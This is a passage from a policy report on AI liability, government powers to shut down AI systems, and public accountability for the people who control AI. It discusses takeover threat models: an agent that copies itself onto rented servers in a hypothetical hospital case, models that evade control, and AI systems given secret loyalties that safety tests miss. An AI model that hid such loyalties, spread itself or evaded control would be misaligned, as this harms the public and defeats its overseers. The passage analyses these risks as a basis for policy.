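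The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but only individuals can claim. It would not help a government whose portal an AI agent had entered, or a person whom a bank's faulty system had wrongly refused a loan. A model that its developer only tests internally may not count as a product on the market.

A second directive might have helped the loan applicant. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant therefore still depends mainly on national law, which differs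 between the 27 member states.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability works best when a company can pay for all the harm it might cause. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they have invested, so once a company's assets are gone, further damage costs its owners nothing. For a company with assets A, the expected payment for a possible accident is

p × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the accident, L the loss, and min(L, A) the smaller of the two amounts.

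Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion and a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so precautions costing up to that amount would be worthwhile for society. But the company's expected payment is only $2 million a year, because it can never pay more than its $2 billion in assets. If the possible damage rose to $1 trillion, the company's expected payment would stay the same. Stricter rules of proof would not change this. After a permanent loss of control, there might also be no court left to award damages.

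Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. If the law required the developer to carry $10 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year for this accident and would have to charge at least that much. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones. Htin adds that insurers collect accident data from many companies and may see patterns that a single company would miss or hide.

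This only works if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers have few past claims to judge by, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. They may therefore charge everyone a similar premium or refuse to cover the worst risks. A legislature could require developers to share the cost of a large accident through a common fund, as American law does for nuclear power plants. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But even a $50 billion fund would cover only half the loss in the example.

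## Giving public authorities the power to stop a system

Fines and damages come only after the harm, so a public authority may also need a stop power, the legal power to block, withdraw or shut down an AI system. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to cut off all customers' access to two of the world's most capable models for 18 days, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Bills in the US and the UK would create a stop power, and the EU already has one.

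### The choices in a stop power

Suppose a hospital's security team finds an AI agent inside its network and traces it to a model that thousands of companies use over the internet. Officials suspect the agent is in other hospitals too but cannot confirm it.

A minister could order a shutdown within hours, but might do so for political reasons. A regulator with technical staff would judge the evidence better. A judge would be more independent than either, but would have to wait for somebody to bring a case. The law also has to set how much proof officials need before they act. Requiring proof that people have already died would delay a shutdown until it was too late, but accepting a rumour would let a company get a competitor shut down with an unsupported claim.

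The order can be addressed to different people, with different side effects.

| Who receives the order | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training, internal use and access through the developer's own service | Copies that others hold |
| A cloud provider | The computers that one customer rents | Copies with other providers |
| A data centre | Everything in the building, including the work of unrelated customers | Copies in other buildings |
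| Deployers in certain sectors | Use in hospitals or power companies, for example | All other use |

In the hospital case, an order to the developer would do the most good with the least damage if only the developer holds the weights. If the agent has copied itself to rented servers, officials also need to be able to give orders to the cloud provider.

None of these orders can recall weights that a developer has published. An authority can make the developer take down the file and ask hosting sites to delete their copies, but it cannot find every private computer that already has one. It also has no direct power over a data centre abroad and depends on the government there to act. This is another reason to require public approval before a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

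### How the US government withdrew two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The framework would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

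Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed an export licence before it gave any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and on the same day it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

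The government had acted after another American company warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Attackers could use it to make the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* names Amazon as the apparent source of the warning. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

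The Commerce Department used a tool called an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown found three things about this one that were new:

- The department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights.
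- It treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software.
- It relied partly on a rule against military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world.

Congress was already considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

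The government then lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Access returned on 1 July.

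OpenAI's next model had meanwhile raised the same concerns. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this kind of review "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

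### Is this a licensing system?

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also agrees, and predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

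A company that has seen a competitor lose its models acts as if it needed a licence, even when no law requires approval. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, holding it back until officials agreed to a wider release. A competitor had lost its two best models a fortnight earlier.

The order's denial is accurate, but it covers only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. Another Just Security article argued that a compulsory system would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly block one without it. That may be true of a formal licensing rule, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than 18 days, and a company that complies with an informal request has no order to challenge.

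A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria so that applicants know what to prove. But the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, kept it secret, and was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts this work needs. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS reproduced.

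Still, the episode showed that a government can stop a hosted model within a day. Even the Center for American Progress, which warns about abuse of this power, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But nobody outside the government could check whether it was.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress on the power to stop AI systems is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same as California's SB 53. The incident must also involve weapons help that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,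 or a model that evades control.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is a looser test than the word "imminent" suggests. It lets the Secretary act on a present risk even if the harm is years away. For example, a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years arguably poses a present risk today. A drafter who wants officials to wait for an emergency would have to specify that the harm itself must be close.

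In the hospital case, the Secretary would make a preliminary determination and serve a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger is too close to wait. Once the order is served, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show "adequate evidence" for the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To continue, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.

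Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. A developer could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, no judge would ever do so. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models would have fitted within that period. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders. Publishing provisional orders too, with sensitive details removed, would correct the worst feature of what happened in June.

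The bill is better on partial measures, because an order can restrict certain users, purposes or means of access and leave the rest alone. An order can also cover internal use and development. Breaking one would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A cloud provider that keeps running the model after learning of the order might fall into the last group, but a stranger who downloaded the weights a year ago and works alone probably would not.

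Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the Act. This is meant to prevent another improvised order. However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason the official gives. In June the Commerce Department cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, and an official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the time limits could cite the same grounds again.

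Another bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, depending on how serious the incident is. Anthropic's experience shows why the smaller steps are useful. The letter of 12 June concerned only foreign users, but Americans also lost access because the company could not quickly separate the two groups.

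The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were still preparing a different bill, which Semafor then considered the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. This authority would go beyond existing law and the proposals in Congress at the time. After losing its own models, the company asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

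On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

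Anthropic's draft bill sets a much heavier burden of proof than the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thinks the draft would make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would limit what state courts and legislatures can do.

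The draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failed containment and automated AI research, as Hashim acknowledges. A company that lost its main product because of an unpublished letter also has good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft involves the judge too early. In the hospital case, officials would have to assemble detailed technical evidence while the agent was still spreading, and the people best able to supply the facts would work for the developer. A court should decide whether a model stays off for months, but it does not need to approve the initial shutdown.

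After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the draft.

### The British kill switch and the government's alternative

Britain has few frontier developers, so its debate has focused more on data centres and customers. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the superintelligence bill, first proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

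In August, Lord Clement-Jones tabled a wider version in the House of Lords that would also cover AI systems used by many people or by essential services. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let the minister act only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. Catastrophic means large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

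These conditions fit the hospital case well because the break-in has already begun. They would not let a minister stop a model that failed a safety test but had not yet entered any network.

The amendment does more than the American bills to make sure a shutdown would work. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

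The amendment's protection for companies is weaker than it looks. The High Court could cancel requirements and order compensation, which neither American bill seems to offer. But the text refers to the wrong subsections, so it is unclear which orders a company could challenge. A shutdown would also have no expiry date, and the clause would have no effect until ministers made regulations under it.

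In early September, peers were urging the government to adopt emergency powers of this kind. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The objection is fair, because dependence would make ministers reluctant to use the power, and in June British customers lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington.

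The government did not adopt the kill switch. In August it had already proposed a different stop power, modelled on the one Britain used against Huawei equipment in its phone networks. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes orders that would tell companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove its products. Such an order could protect every hospital in the country from a dangerous model without its foreign developer's cooperation. But ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, so a developer might lose its customers without learning why.

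On 12 October the government went further, promising to consider how the bill could protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also announced work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

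A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled the clause on inspecting AI companies. If a power company uses a model, or builds on one with open weights, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refuses, according to Smith. The details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

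The October clause mainly provides information, and the August powers offer a way to act on it. Together they could give ministers a workable power to stop AI systems in essential services, but not in the rest of the economy. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that 26 October was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. She also fears that developers will delay releases in Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 7 percent of model releases already came to Britain later than to the United States or not at all, compared with 11 percent for the EU.

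### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

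The Act sets a low threshold for such a request, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". But the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition, although withdrawal is the harsher step. A careful Commission would meet the condition anyway, since it might have to defend its decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

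The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, but the Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent. Its small evaluation unit would probably struggle to test a model, write a decision and answer the provider's lawyers within a week. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market, so a developer could go on running a model in California even if the Commission kept it from customers in Paris.

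### Comparing the powers

| Regime | Who decides | What the authority must show | Speed and length | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nothing in public | Same day; lasted 18 days | An ordinary lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | On delivery; 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, notice to Congress, court review of final orders |
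| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Only after the court rules | A judge decides beforehand |
| House of Lords amendment | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe AI has contributed to a dangerous compromise | At once; no fixed end | Report to Parliament, some access to the High Court |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Usually after ten working days or more; no fixed end | Hearing, EU courts |

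The voluntary White House accord does not appear in the table because it gives nobody the power to stop anything.

Speed and safeguards need not conflict as much as the table suggests. The FRONTIER Act is fast because the order comes before the hearing, so letting a judge review a provisional order after a week would not delay it.

### A wrongful shutdown or a late one

A mistaken shutdown costs money and can lead to deaths, because hospitals, companies and the people who defend computer networks lose a tool they depend on. Smith gives the example of somebody using OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. If those tools had been off that week, an attacker might have found the flaw first. If authorities repeatedly made such mistakes, developers would also learn to keep quiet about near misses.

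A late shutdown can be worse, because some harm, such as the spread of a model's weights, is permanent.

A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, L the loss it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. A shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × L > C, or *p* > C/L

Suppose that turning off a widely used model costs its developer and customers $100 million a day, so a three-day stop costs $300 million. If the danger is an attack that would do $1 billion in damage, the threshold in both American drafts, officials should be at least 30 percent sure before they act. If the attack could do $100 billion in damage, being 0.3 percent sure is enough.

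Over 18 days the cost rises to $1.8 billion. That exceeds the damage the smaller attack could do, so a shutdown that long would be a mistake even if the attack were certain. For the larger attack, officials would need a probability of only 1.8 percent. *L* also shrinks if copies of the model are running elsewhere, because the shutdown then prevents less damage. These figures are invented, and in a real emergency nobody would know *p* to within a factor of ten. But the formula shows why officials should need more evidence for longer shutdowns and smaller dangers, instead of applying one standard of proof to every shutdown.

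A legislature could turn this into a two-stage power. For the first few days, a named official with reasonable grounds could restrict a model after consulting technical staff, and would have to publish the order and the kind of danger involved. To extend the restriction beyond a week, the official would have to persuade a judge, who would weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of leaving it on. The order should cover only the users and functions necessary to contain the danger. If the official had no reasonable grounds, the state should compensate the developer and its customers, as the House of Lords amendment would allow.

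The developer should have to prove once a year that it can carry out such an order. Anthropic could turn off two models worldwide in an afternoon but could not turn them off only for foreigners, which it would have learned from a drill before the letter arrived.

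## Keeping those who control AI accountable to the public

Every safeguard described so far puts somebody in charge of AI, such as a minister, a regulator or a company's board. But the public may be unable to control those people. For example, a president could have full control of an AI police force that obeys every order, while citizens have no control over the president. The revision question, whether the public can later change the arrangement by lawful means, addresses this danger.

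### Seizing power with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people take over a state, even an established democracy. Their argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. These people can refuse, and their refusal can stop the attempt.
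3. AI systems could take over much of this work, and would obey whoever controls them unless their developers had built them to refuse.
4. A small group in command of enough AI systems would therefore need very few human helpers.

South Korea shows why the second step matters. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

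Suppose each person who receives an unlawful order refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, a plot that needs 50 people has a 99.5 percent chance of meeting at least one refusal, while a plot that needs three has a 27 percent chance. But real refusals are not independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on Naunihal Singh's research on coups as coordination problems, in which military units' compliance depends partly on who seems to be in control and how much support they expect. A group that controlled an army's communications could therefore reduce refusals by making its victory look certain, long before machines replaced any soldiers.

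Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at a developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that safety tests don't detect and that the systems later act on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that this loyalty could spread widely because an entire AI workforce might derive from a few compromised systems. Finally, a few insiders could keep the most capable model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and some trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually start to use it for their own ends.

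Armies and ministries still depend on people, so the argument is a warning about the future. But surveillance and paperwork don't require robots, so a government could automate them well before its infantry.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do. That would help a great deal, provided nobody could secretly retrain the systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that a ruler who automates his army depends on the companies that supply and maintain the systems. Those companies can also refuse to cooperate, but a few suppliers are easier to bribe or threaten than 100,000 soldiers.

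Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could seize power, and they could divide their AI systems in the same way. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that this works only if no coalition can block every path to recovery. Suppose a court can order a cloud provider to cut off a rogue police system, parliament can stop paying for it, and the police chief can return to manual work. If all three steps require the same company's login service, whoever controls that service can block them all. A set that contains at least one part of every path is called a hitting set. Here the smallest hitting set has one member, the login service, so the three safeguards together offer little more protection than one would.

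A rival's AI may also fall too far behind to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth speeds up. If output doubles every year, a country six months behind always has 71 percent of the leader's output. But if successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the same country has half the leader's output after 18 months and about a fifth after 22.5 months. Whether AI will cause such growth is uncertain, and followers can often copy or buy what the leader has.

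A more practical objection is that coups are no longer the usual way democracies are lost. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research by Nancy Bermeo and others, who found that elected leaders more often erode democracy by expanding their own powers. AI would help these leaders too, for example by making it cheaper to watch the opposition. A law aimed only at coups would miss this kind of erosion, because each step may be legal.

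### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that nobody has to plan. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people have formal powers, such as votes, consumer choice and legal rights, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less, and competition pushes companies and states to replace them even if their leaders would prefer not to. People's formal powers then weaken too, because those who control the wealth can use it to shape laws and opinion. In the end people may be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin et al.).

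Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on 30 million workers. A general strike would soon cut off most of that revenue, so the government has to listen to them. If it later gets most of its revenue from three AI companies, the same strike would hardly hurt it, but any one of the companies could put pressure on it by threatening to move abroad.

Formal powers can protect people whom the economy does not need. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway draws a large income from oil and is still a democracy. But today's workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to become pensioners, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Many countries that found oil before they had such institutions fared worse. Their experience, compared with Norway's, suggests strengthening voting,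 courts and public finances before people lose their economic bargaining power.

Another reply is that people could own the AI companies. If pension funds held most of the shares, citizens would receive the profits even without jobs. This might solve the problem of income, but it would give citizens influence only if the shares carried votes.

### Who can change Anthropic's course

The votes attached to the shares Anthropic has sold to the public can almost never decide anything. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Its structure, which the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "novel", divides power between seven co-founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company.

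| Group | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Elect four of the seven directors, and choose new trustees | Vote on most other matters |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1 percent of the general vote through one special share, which is enough to elect the other three directors | Elect the trust's four directors |
| Public shareholders | Cast the other 49.9 percent, together with other holders of ordinary shares | Outvote the co-founders |
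| Amazon, Google and other partners | Enforce their contracts with the company | Vote their special class of shares, except where the law requires it |
| Employees | Vote on a few limited matters through a separate class of shares | Vote that class on general matters |

According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), public shareholders generally cannot affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". The one exception is that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among the public's votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days, which could take decades. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would keep their say over the share after doing so.

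The trust has no end date. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it has five seats, one of them vacant when the company filed its prospectus, and that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The four trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The public has no part in choosing them.

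It is harder to tell who could overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that found a supermajority of investors could end it. In early October, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter at the time and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust can check the founders only while the employees support it.

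Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors a legal defence if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model would have to rely on other laws.

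The structure protects the company from investors who want faster releases, which is a benefit if profit is the main threat to safety. But large bills may create the same pressure. According to Zinner, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. The share sale left the company with about $117 billion. That would cover the first year but only about an eighth of the total, so trustees who wanted a long pause would have to find a way to pay for computers that brought in no revenue.

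Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Several of the bills discussed above would ban or license this work. Until one of them passes, directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees and founders decide whether the company does it. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders asks whether Americans are comfortable with a few very rich men shaping the future "without any democratic input or oversight". His examples include Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but his question applies equally to well-meaning trustees.

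OpenAI gives public officials a somewhat larger role under an agreement it reached with state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. But one critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it to make selling shares easier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Moving control of AI from companies to the state does not by itself ensure accountability to the public, as a dispute over military AI shows. Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models under contracts that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the later court opinion.

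On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Its reasons included the company's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. Officials also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which made them doubt the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested they had misunderstood the exchange.

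Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that the court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, a parallel designation under a broader law from 2018.

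The majority in Washington held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. By this reasoning, almost any company that updates its models could be a supply-chain risk. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

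Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, such as sabotage, but not a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters elect the president, who appoints the Secretary of War, but they don't choose who runs Anthropic. If a company can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out, it holds some military power without being accountable to the public. A company with worse aims could use the same kind of contract term to obstruct a legitimate defence.

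But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is outdated or incomplete. US policy on autonomous weapons is largely a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and most of the rules on surveillance date from a time when people had to read what the state collected. Anthropic's contract set limits where Congress had not. The department could have respected both its own judgement and Anthropic's by buying another company's model. Instead, it designated Anthropic a risk, which also discouraged other suppliers from refusing, even though the research on coups suggests that refusal is worth protecting.

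The case also shows the limits of going to court after an agency has acted. The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The judges held that any failure to warn Anthropic beforehand was harmless, because the company had since made its case to the department and lost. If agencies expect courts to rule this way, they have little reason to hear a company's case before acting.

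On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation remains in force in the meantime. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

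Anthropic at least knew the stated reasons and could challenge them. The public knows much less about how the government judges new models before release, because the administration has kept its testing framework secret. Without seeing it, voters cannot tell whether officials are holding back dangerous models or rewarding companies that cooperate.

### What polls show

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The gap is far too large to be due to sampling error, since chance would rarely move a result of 64 percent by more than three points in a random sample of 1,000 people.

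Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that figure combines those who were somewhat concerned with those who were very concerned.

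These answers give legislators a reason to act but do not show which policies respondents want. Someone who says "too fast" may be thinking of jobs, children's chatbots or loss of control, and may favour anything from a ban to better schools. The questions do not mention the drawbacks of restricting AI, such as a delayed medicine. They also leave out who should control AI, so a president could cite the same 64 percent in support of secret powers that most respondents would oppose. American opinion also does not represent opinion in the rest of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America across the 32 countries it covers.

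### Democratic safeguards

Unlike a poll, a legislature can hold hearings, compare costs and hear from minorities, so it should decide the main questions itself: which AI systems officials may stop, and which uses are off limits to the state. In 2026 the US government used procurement law against Anthropic and export law to withdraw the company's models, although Congress wrote neither law for such disputes. Any mandate a legislature gives officials also needs proper debate, which Smith found lacking for Britain's new inspection powers.

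Officials should publish the criteria they use and their reasons for each decision. Some details of a test for cyberattacks must stay secret because they would help attackers, but the government can still publish what kind of danger it tests for, how many models it has held back and for how long. A committee of legislators with security clearance can check the rest.

**Judicial review.** A company or citizen should be able to get a court ruling before an agency's measure does lasting damage. Except in an emergency, the agency should have to give notice before it acts. If the agency invented the emergency, a court should be able to set the measure aside even if the company has since had a hearing, because otherwise an agency could avoid giving notice by claiming an emergency and holding a hearing later.

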